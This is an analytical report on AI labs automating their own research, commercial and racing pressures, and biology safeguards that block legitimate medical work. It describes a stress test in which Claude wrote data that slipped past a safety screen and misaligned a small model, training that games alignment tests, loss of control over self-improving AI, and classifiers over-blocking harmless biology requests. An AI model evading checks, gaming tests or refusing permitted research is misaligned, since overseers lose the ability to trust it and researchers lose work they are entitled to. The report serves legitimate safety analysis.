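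They were surprised enough to change their forecasts. They now think AI will probably reach the level of a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this level roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

Outsiders can't fully check the estimate behind those forecasts because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

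METR also tests public models directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. One of METR's usual measures is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. It rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. These tests measure what a model can do on chosen tasks, not how much a lab gains from it in practice, and they miss any stronger models a lab hasn't released.

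### Whether automation would help every field equally

Optimists about self-improvement argue that AI agents that can design experiments, write code and interpret results can work on any question. A lab could use them for safety research as easily as for capability research, and their skills would carry over to medicine. If all three fields sped up by the same factor, safety research could keep up with capability research without anyone slowing down. OpenAI's Superalignment team based its plan on a similar idea in 2023, when it set out to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher.

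The best evidence for the argument is Anthropic's experiment on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of that gap in about a week. Claude agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

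This is an impressive result on a real safety question, despite the trouble transferring it to full-scale models. But the agents could try an idea, see its score and try again because the researchers already knew the correct answers. A lab that needs a weaker model to supervise a much stronger one will often not have those answers.

How much a field gains from automation depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. *When AI builds itself* cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, which in its usual form is

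overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original working time that AI can speed up and s is how many times faster it does that part. Suppose AI does its part ten times faster. A field in which that part makes up 90% of the time speeds up about 5.3 times. At 60% the gain is 2.2 times, and at 30% only 1.4 times.

Fields where people can check results quickly have the highest shares. A researcher can test a faster training program in minutes and a new training method on small models in hours or days. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence on three of four measures that AI progress has accelerated, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Labs train these models largely on mathematics and programming problems because a computer can check the answers.

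The same pattern appears in science. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* observes that most of the recent discoveries made with AI have come in fields where results can be checked relatively quickly. In mathematics, agents were solving several of Paul Erdős's unsolved problems each month, some of them decades old. Results in the life sciences take longer and cost more to check because they require laboratory tests and, for a drug, years of trials.

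Some safety work is also quick to check. A researcher can measure whether a safeguard classifier blocks a known attack, or whether a monitoring system catches bad behaviour that someone has planted. It is much harder to check whether a model will behave well in situations that nobody has thought to test. Automation could therefore produce rapid progress on the first kind of problem and much less on the second.

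An example with invented figures shows why more ideas aren't enough. Agents propose 1,000 methods for aligning a model, of which 100 work. A test passes 90% of the methods that work and 20% of those that don't. That means 90 working methods and 180 others pass, so two-thirds of the methods that pass don't work. Proposing ten times as many methods would multiply both numbers by ten and leave that share unchanged. If the agents can also practise against the test, the share will probably rise.

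Drug research has the same problem, since most treatments that work in mice fail in people. But clinical trials expose most of these failures before a drug goes on sale, while AI safety has no equally trusted final test.

Speeding up capability and safety research equally would also leave people less time to react. If both doubled their pace, a new generation of models that used to take a year would arrive in six months. The ratio between the two kinds of research would stay the same, but human reviewers and governments would have half as long to respond to each generation.

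### When alignment only looks solved

A good score on an alignment test can be misleading. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of making older Claude models behave better. They trained some models directly on cases similar to those in a test of fictional dilemmas. These models scored better on the test but did no better in separate audits, so a lab that looked only at the test would have overestimated its progress.

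Other training worked better. Teaching a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though advising someone else is a very different situation. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well. This is encouraging for automated safety research, because agents could search for more training methods that carry over to different situations. The audits would need to stay separate from the training, or the agents might just find better ways to pass the test.

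More recent experience at Anthropic is less encouraging. Jack Lindsey, of the company's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, which showed only that some methods carry over to new situations. Lindsey was summarising experience, not reporting a controlled experiment, but he works for a company that has good reason to want its alignment training to work.

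Screening the training data does not remove the problem. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) told Claude to write data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. Claude could practise against the screen, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by using fiction and role-play. The experiment shows that a capable model can learn to get past a check that gives it quick feedback. It is not evidence that Claude would do this unprompted, because Claude was following instructions in a stress test.

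That matters more if AI systems start to build their successors. Anthropic says it is least certain how the alignment problem would turn out in that case. Well-aligned models might discover solutions that people have missed, or be wise enough to stop development if they found none. But the rare faults in today's models could grow more frequent and harder to understand with each generation, until people lost control. Anthropic thinks it may not manage to build the tools needed to tell which was happening.

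## Commercial and competitive pressures on research priorities

Anthropic and OpenAI are automating AI research although nobody knows whether alignment would hold once models built their successors. Customers, investors, employees and rival labs all give them reasons to continue. These groups want different things, and some also fund or demand safety research.

### Customers and computing bills

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but made a net loss of $23.3 billion, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Most of that loss was an accounting charge on the company's financing. Its operating loss, which excludes that charge, was $567 million, whereas it had made an operating profit the quarter before. Quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed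 and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

Customers have mainly paid for technical skills. Cory Weinberg's profile of Amodei for the news site The Information, *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic's Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* (2026), attributes Anthropic's growth largely to its models' skill in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model needs the first two to help build its successor, so companies that pay for better coding also fund progress towards self-improvement, even if they don't intend to.

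Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months, AP reports. At its third-quarter rate, its revenue over those 12 months would be $68 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes another $150–175 billion in estimated compute payments.

Anthropic may not have to pay all of these bills. In *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) counts $213.8 billion in arrangements that depend on a supplier's financing, buildings or permits, or that one side can end. From early 2027, either Anthropic or SpaceX can also end their two computing contracts, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, on 90 days' notice. Even without the whole $213.8 billion, Anthropic's commitments would total about $680 billion.

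A lab that has rented chips years ahead pays for them whether or not they earn anything, so it wants a model that makes each chip-hour as valuable as possible. A delay that seems short to a safety researcher can be expensive for a company of Anthropic's size. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by a hypothetical 10%, holding it back for a month of extra safety tests would cost about $570 million in sales at the third-quarter rate, roughly the company's operating loss for the whole quarter.

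Anthropic also spends most of its compute on developing future products. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and less than a third of that went to serving customers, Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If research took two-thirds of the bill, and safety got the same 6% of research compute that Anthropic measured for one week in July, safety research cost about $360 million. The company can recover the rest of its research spending only if its next models sell.

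OpenAI is under more financial strain than Anthropic. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned, while Anthropic spent about $1.03, although the two companies may not calculate the loss in the same way. Google DeepMind depends less on selling models, because its parent company earns most of its money from advertising.

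Customers will also pay for some safety research. Businesses want models that follow instructions, don't make things up and resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document to hijack the model that reads it. Fortune describes this overlap between alignment research and what customers want under the heading "Safety leads to sales". Customers have much less reason to pay for research into how future models might deceive their developers, because it doesn't improve products in the near term.

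Leaders can resist pressure to save money. Weinberg reports that Amodei kept Anthropic's biology classifiers when the company's finance team complained that they were reducing profit margins.

### Investors and public opinion

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. This initial public offering (IPO) raised $81.3 billion, and a private sale raised another $26 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Together these sums would cover the next year's $70 billion of commitments about one and a half times. So for now, Anthropic can afford to delay a model more easily than its operating results suggest.

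Anthropic will probably have to raise money again. Eric Ries, an entrepreneur who has advised Amodei on governance, told Weinberg that the need to keep raising money gives investors "tremendous power", and asked what will happen when the share price falls. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if Anthropic makes a safety decision that is bad for profits, its share price will react and investors will have a reason to press the company. At the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that models are safe and under human control.

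In August 2026 Axios relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic was trying to reassure investors before its IPO by talking about a bigger push into health care and biology. Amodei wrote on X that he hoped for "some early glimmers in the coming months". Lloyd Price, the adviser who called the move into health care a "hearts-and-minds play", told Axios that it also gives AI companies a new source of revenue.

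Earlier in the year, Amodei had rejected much the same idea. Weinberg reports that a director suggested a charm offensive about AI's benefits in areas such as drug discovery, and that Amodei replied, "The stakes here are more existential." Anthropic then ran a television advertisement during the World Cup that opened with dark images, including a row of tombstones. One fund manager who had met the company wished Amodei would "stop scaring everyone".

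This sequence is consistent with Anthropic stressing medicine because investors wanted to hear about it, but it doesn't show that investors caused the medical work. Anthropic launched its drug programme in June, before the reported effort to reassure investors, and Amodei had published his hopes for AI in biology in 2024. Investor pressure probably affected how heavily the company promoted the programme more than whether it had one.

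Investors also heard about work much closer to self-improvement. Anthropic promoted Claude's skill at designing AI chips, according to The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude’s Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that a team of 15 already uses Claude to design Anthropic's own chips, and that OpenAI designed its "Jalapeño" chip with help from its models. Better chips would make it cheaper to train the next model, which could then help design better chips, so investors who want growth have good reason to favor this work.

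Anthropic has set aside at least one of its stated principles for money. Amodei has written that democracies should use AI to weaken autocracies, but Anthropic accepted investment from the governments of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. In an internal message quoted by Weinberg, Amodei wrote that refusing to let any bad person benefit from the company's success was a difficult principle to run a business on.

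*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports that 64% of US adults hold that view, including majorities of both parties, and that only 8% think development is too slow. If labs or lawmakers acted on this, they would slow capability research. Medical results could improve the companies' image, but they wouldn't address the concern about speed. Axios suggests that such results could even add to public anger if people came to think an AI company was putting profits ahead of patients.

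### Employees and donors

Skilled researchers are hard to replace, so their opinions matter to a lab. Many of Anthropic's first employees came from the AI safety community, and many belonged to effective altruism, a movement whose followers try to work out how their money and careers can help others most. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites three former employees and two other people familiar with the company who said it had at times struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew. The company now has more than 5,000 employees.

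Some former allies have turned against Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the company, resigned in September 2026 over safety concerns. On the day of the IPO, he joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters who were demanding a ban on recursive self-improvement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". This second-hand report of opinion is weak evidence of the actual risk, but a lab that loses safety researchers' trust will find it harder to hire them.

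Anthropic's employees now have a large financial stake in the company too. NPR estimates that its 5,300 employees hold $232 billion in total, an average of about $44 million each. If that total includes the seven founders, who each hold more than $20 billion, the average for everyone else is at most about $17 million. A 1% fall in the share price would cost employees $2.3 billion in total. A researcher who asks for a delay may now be asking colleagues to give up a lot of money.

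Fore (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Amodei has reportedly worried that AI workers are putting money before the mission. Anthropic asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. The question can't filter out many people, since any candidate can guess the right answer.

Donors had more influence in the company's early years. Its first funders included Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and the since-imprisoned Sam Bankman-Fried, all prominent supporters of effective altruism. Weinberg reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs a rival lab, was also an early investor. The company can now raise more than $100 billion from the markets, so it no longer needs such backers.

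Anthropic's employees may become the larger donors. The IPO made people sympathetic to effective altruism into billionaires and multimillionaires. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, objects to the influence this gives them. If they fund independent safety research, the field could have far more money than it has now, but it would also depend on the share price of a company it may need to criticise.

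### How rivalry can lower safety

A lab's leaders may want to be more careful and still cut precautions because they fear that a rival will get ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described this problem mathematically in a report that the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. They imagined several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. The model uses five quantities:

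- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ.
- μ sets how much capability matters. When it is small, a team can gain more by skimping on safety than by being good at building AI.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is the enmity between teams. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. At 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

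The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If the AI works, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and every other team gets 1 − e. After a disaster, everyone gets 0.

If two teams have e = 1 and μ = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's, they are in the same position, so they choose the same s and each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team lowers s by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth s more to it than losing, so this raises its expected payoff by about 0.01 × s. But its AI is also slightly more dangerous in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005.

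The gain exceeds the cost as long as s is above 0.5, so both teams keep cutting until they reach 0.5. Neither can then do better by changing its own choice, a situation known as a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is 50%, even though both teams would have been better off with full safety and the same even odds of winning. For any number of teams that know nothing about capabilities, the result is

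s = μ / (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
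| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less hostility between teams lowers the risk in every case. Adding teams usually raises it, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. For example, when the importance of capability (μ) is 5 and hostility (e) is 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

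More surprisingly, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to reduce safety enough to stop the runner-up from overtaking it. Its safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity between teams. With full enmity (a value of 1) and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

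Frontier labs know quite a lot about one another, but less about one another's unreleased models. Public benchmarks rank the released models, and in November OpenAI and Anthropic published records of their pretraining progress. According to NPR, Altman has described the rivalry as a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and called it a bad thing. In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, the race is safer when teams know less about one another's progress. But they point out that secrecy can also prevent the trust that teams need for an agreement. Labs would also struggle to verify a joint slowdown without sharing more information.

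The model is useful for showing how careful people can end up taking risks that none of them would choose alone, but its percentages are not forecasts. It has only one race, one winner and one disaster, while real labs release one AI system after another and can learn from small failures. In the model, every precaution also slows a lab down, which is wrong for safety research that makes products more reliable.

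Early in 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise not to release a model unless it could guarantee adequate protection in advance. The promise had been part of its responsible scaling policy, a set of rules on the safeguards its models need. Weinberg quotes Kaplan's explanation to *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

### The race to the top

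Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety. In his November essay, he explains that the "race to the top" means showing that a responsible practice is possible and then using the market to make rivals adopt it, not rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

He gives recruitment as an example. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

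In the racing model, a precaution always slows a team down. If the precaution attracts better researchers, it could instead make the team faster, which would remove the reason to cut it. This is most likely for practices that outsiders can see and that are easy to copy, such as publishing a detailed risk report. A lab that delays its best model by three months gives up much more, and its rivals may use those months to catch up. Anthropic made a promise about releases, but its rivals did not respond in a way that let it keep the promise.

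Amodei's evidence is his own experience, and he has an interest in the conclusion, but a critic offers some support. CA23's *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026) calls the company's strategy "deeply flawed" but accepts that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

Amodei writes that the leading company can pull others upwards with more force, but he acknowledges that being ahead also accelerates the field. CA23 describes Anthropic's actual strategy as racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pausing to use its lead for alignment research. It puts the expected lead at less than a month, which might leave time for a few more tests but hardly for a new line of research.

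### The dispute over Anthropic's record

In October 2026, Amodei and Nathan Calvin of Encode argued publicly about whether Anthropic still puts safety first. The immediate cause was a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had shown to a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal policy work, said the draft put the company's existing proposals into legal language, and that ideas such as pacing were still too new to include. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) took the decision to circulate such a bill as a very bad sign.

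Calvin listed nine criticisms, and Amodei replied to them in groups.

| Calvin's criticisms | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has its own chip team, compute deals worth $500 billion and a model that leads 26% of its AI development, and it uses massive amounts of compute to speed up AI research | This is ordinary business and predates his call for pacing |
| It dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own, and added a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules for models used inside the company | It needs the flexibility |
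| It told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked people came from a misconfiguration, commented that "you can't do safety from second place", and circulated a draft bill that would override parts of state law | It could have handled these better, but a company should not expect to make no mistakes |

Amodei answered with his own list of decisions from the past year that he says cost Anthropic money and improved safety. The company supported SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, when regulation was politically unpopular. It put strict biology filters on its models and delayed the release of Claude Mythos. It refused the Pentagon's terms for using its models, supported limits on chip exports and declined to sell to companies based in China. It also published long safety reports and gave 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

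Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions hurt Anthropic significantly, though he thinks other legitimate considerations forced the company to make several of them. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) offers some outside evidence of this harm, reporting that the company's positions had strained its relations with developers, policymakers and partners by the summer of 2026.

The venture capitalist Bill Gurley, who has not invested in Anthropic, told Weinberg that the company supports regulation to shape rules that would hold back its competitors. This motive could explain some of the lobbying, but it doesn't explain well why Anthropic turned away Chinese customers or delayed a finished model.

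Calvin and Amodei can both be right, because their lists mostly cover different things. Most of Amodei's examples are about who may use a model, for what, and under which laws, while Calvin's first four are about how fast Anthropic builds its next model. Of Amodei's examples, only the Mythos delay clearly held back a whole model, and a lab can delay a release while still using the model for its own research. His list is good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety, but weak evidence that it has slowed capability research.

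An older charge is that people worried about safety started the race they now feel obliged to run. Amodei led the OpenAI team that built GPT-3, and several members of that team founded Anthropic with him. The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that he wanted to train the model on all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer, while some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually. GPT-3 led to ChatGPT, which prompted Google and many others to invest heavily in the same approach.

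The same group sometimes slowed OpenAI down. A former OpenAI leader told Weinberg that in 2019 the safety team's concerns delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft by several months. But the delay was short and GPT-3 changed the whole industry, so the charge that the group accelerated the race seems largely fair for those years. Nobody can say how much later the race would have started without them, since Google had invented GPT-3's underlying design and might eventually have scaled it up.

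Lab leaders now say that they can't stop the AI race but can at least run it more safely than their competitors. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, the AI researcher Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) is unsure whether that makes it right to take part, but he is confident that anyone who does must also do everything possible to change the circumstances. By that standard, Amodei's proposals for legislation and pacing count in his favour, while a draft bill that omits pacing counts against him.

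### Whether medical goals add a separate push

If Anthropic closed its drug programme, its plans for the next general model would hardly change, because it would still owe hundreds of billions of dollars for computing, its customers would still want better coding models, and OpenAI would still be trying to overtake it.

The order of events also suggests that medicine is not the main cause of the race between the labs. ChatGPT Health and Anthropic's drug programme both date from 2026, more than three years after the labs began competing over general models.

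A lab with only medical goals would probably choose its research differently. It would want better models, but it would have little reason to worry about a rival releasing one a few weeks earlier. It would also spend more on laboratory data, since a shortage of data limits what any model can do in biology. Isomorphic Labs, the nearest example, will spend its latest funding on AI and clinical staff working on drugs, and Axios reports no plan to use it for chatbot development.

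Medicine matters as a personal motive. Amodei went into AI because he wanted to speed up biomedical research, and he might never have founded a lab otherwise. The prospect of medical advances may also attract employees who would not work for a company that only sold coding tools. These motives help explain why people build AI at all, but they explain much less about why people build it as fast as they do.

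The prospect of cures may also affect that speed by making a slowdown harder to defend. In the September essay that NPR quotes, Amodei wrote that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits". A company can use this argument against a strict law or a long pause even if medicine accounts for a tiny share of its compute and revenue. The hope of cures would then add to pressure that comes mainly from customers and rivals. Yet Amodei called for a slower pace in the same essay, so a lab leader can expect AI to bring cures without concluding that the next model has to come sooner.

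## Biological safeguards and their cost to medical research

Medical research adds little to the race between labs, but it conflicts directly with the safeguards that keep AI models from helping someone make a biological weapon. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it promoted the model for drug discovery but blocked it from answering almost all biology questions. AI researchers soon objected, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

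### Why the same knowledge can heal or harm

Vaccine designers need much of the same knowledge as someone who wants to make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples of this overlap. Manufacturers of live vaccines must grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

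General reasoning about biology is dual-use too. Anthropic tested Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, on a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. The model had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished data from the company Dyno Therapeutics. It outperformed specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for the task. The skill could help gene therapy researchers, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

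A request often doesn't reveal the purpose behind it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse, including in biology, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company stopped several scientists whose research could have contributed to biological weapons, but couldn't determine whether their work was legitimate. An automated filter is unlikely to judge this much better than investigators who have looked into a case.

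### How labs measure uplift

A finding of uplift depends on who uses the model, what other tools they could have used and what they are trying to do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) shows that the labs have answered these questions differently. The table gives the level at which each policy called for stronger protection in December 2025.

| Lab | Who gets the help | Point of comparison | What the help leads to |
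|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | None named in the definition | Making or obtaining a weapon and using it |
| OpenAI | "Novices" with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 | Creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| Google DeepMind | People or groups with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |

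The baseline for measuring uplift matters more as chatbots improve. If a lab compares its new model with everything already on the market, each rival's release makes the new model's measured uplift smaller, even though the help available to an attacker has grown. OpenAI and Google DeepMind avoid this by using the world before modern chatbots as their baseline. In 2026 Anthropic described uplift as capabilities that an attacker "could not find anywhere else", which is a harder standard for a model to meet.

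The most direct test of biological risk is to give some people the model and others only the usual tools. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) lists such a trial among its biological tests of Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Specialists scored the plans, which averaged 25% without Claude and 63% with it.

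The difference is large, but each group had only about ten people, and writing a good plan is still far from making a weapon. Anthropic concluded that it couldn't rule out dangerous uplift, so it released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards.

In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site tested practical skill in a randomised trial that gave 153 novices laboratory tasks relevant to work with viruses. Four of the 77 people who could use chatbots completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The chatbot group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. It suggests that chatbots at the time improved people's written plans much more than their laboratory work. Models have advanced a great deal since.

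Labs have also begun to worry that experts could misuse their models. Anthropic now uses two main levels for chemical and biological risk, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. The system card for Fable 5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In one exercise, which teams carried out on paper, generalist biologists using Mythos 5 outperformed specialists.

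The "significant uplift" finding therefore rests on Anthropic's judgement of many tests. No experiment has shown that someone came closer to a working weapon, and nobody should run one. For Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic had experts try to draw out dangerous help, ran automated tests, and held a tabletop exercise that paired PhD biologists with AI experts. The model was more capable than Mythos 5, but Anthropic judged that it was still short of the next risk level.

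MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that this conclusion depends heavily on tests run with people. To the reviewers' knowledge, Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since May. Tests with people can capture skills that a multiple-choice exam misses, but they are slow and hard for outsiders to repeat. A company that releases a new model every few months may struggle to run them for each release.

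OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached similar but more tentative conclusions in 2025. OpenAI wrote early that year that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In July it began treating its ChatGPT agent as having reached the level in the table, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. In August Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had reached an early-warning level below the company's formal threshold. Both companies acted as a precaution.

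### How the safeguards work

A lab can start by leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data. More than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on sensitive biological data used in training, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). A model can't repeat a document that was never in its training data, but it may still infer some of the content. Anthropic's virus-shell test shows that a model can do well at a specialised task without explicit training for it. Removing data also affects every user, since a lab can't easily restore the missing knowledge for a trusted vaccine researcher.

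Next, the lab trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. This costs little to run, but it relies on the model to detect the danger, and people keep looking for wording that gets past the refusal.

Labs therefore add safeguard classifiers. To build one, Anthropic writes a set of rules, which it calls a constitution, describing what to allow and block. It produces training examples from those rules, trains the classifier on them, and tests it on both harmless and harmful material. Anthropic deliberately includes a safety margin in the rules, so the classifier blocks some requests that are very likely harmless.

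When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a less capable Claude model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a "fallback". The fallback model was Opus 4.8 at launch and Opus 5 by August. A fallback is less frustrating than a refusal, but the user loses the skills that made Fable 5 worth choosing.

Labs also look for misuse after it happens. Anthropic normally keeps conversations with its strongest models for 30 days, which lets it detect an attack spread over many requests. It says it doesn't train on this data. It can suspend an account, but it tells users that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

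Finally, scientists can apply for a version with fewer restrictions. OpenAI has separate schemes for its ordinary models and for GPT-Rosalind, its biology model. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which covers the ordinary models, asks organisations for additional information about themselves and their planned work. Axios reports that applicants for GPT-Rosalind also need strong security and governance controls.

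Anthropic's equivalent is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. Members can use Mythos models with safeguards designed for professional research, while protections in other areas remain in place.

### Why most blocked requests are harmless

If attackers are rare, even an accurate classifier will block more innocent people than attackers. Suppose 10 of 1,000,000 conversations about biology with a model are harmful, and the classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It would flag about 5,000 harmless conversations and about 10 harmful ones.

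| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | About 10 | About 5,000 | About 5,010 |
| Not flagged | About 0 | About 994,990 | About 994,990 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

Only about one in 500 flagged conversations is harmful. For half of them to be harmful, the classifier could wrongly flag at most one in 100,000 harmless conversations, which is 1/500 of the rate in the example.

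The 0.5% in this example is realistic for a classifier that covers a narrow set of topics. When Anthropic tested an early version of its current method in 2025, the classifiers blocked an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and raised the cost of running the model by about 24%.

Checking all 5,010 flagged conversations by hand would take one reviewer about 21 working weeks, at ten minutes each. The reviewer would often be unable to tell whether a flag was correct, because the conversation may not make the scientist's purpose clear.

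The average false-alarm rate also doesn't show who gets blocked. Suppose that virologists have 10,000 of the million conversations and receive half of the false alarms. The classifier then interrupts 25% of their legitimate conversations and about 0.25% of everyone else's, but the lab could truthfully report a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

Vetted access works well here. The AI lab could halve its false alarms by moving those 10,000 conversations, 1% of the total, to a version that doesn't raise them. But someone planning an attack from inside a vetted laboratory would then face weaker safeguards.

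### What blocked researchers lose

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. That figure covers safeguards against hacking and attempts to copy the model as well as those for biology and chemistry, and it includes sessions by programmers who never ask about biology. It is almost useless for judging a biologist's experience, because the company sent most biology and chemistry requests to the older model.

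A scientist responding to the Nigerian government's call for a vaccine against Lassa fever, which is endemic in Nigeria, has described running into biological safeguards when asking AI models which strains of the virus the vaccine should cover. ChatGPT and Claude both limited their help. Another developer's model gave much more, and the project went ahead. The scientist supports such safeguards but asks whether they reduce the risk or just send people to a different company.

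A safeguard's value depends on how capable the other available models are. If another model is just as good, the safeguard delays an honest scientist and barely slows an attacker. If the restricted model can do things that no other model can, blocking it still keeps those abilities from an attacker. One scientist's account can't show how often such blocks happen, and no lab appears to have published the share of legitimate vaccine or disease research that its safeguards interrupt.

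OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers" doing beneficial work. Anthropic has said it knew its early restrictions would be frustrating but judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote its classifier's rules with advice from inside and outside experts, then retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. The change mainly helped people asking about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, along with doctors and nurses doing clinical work. Fable 5 still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic said the model was not yet usable for professional drug development.

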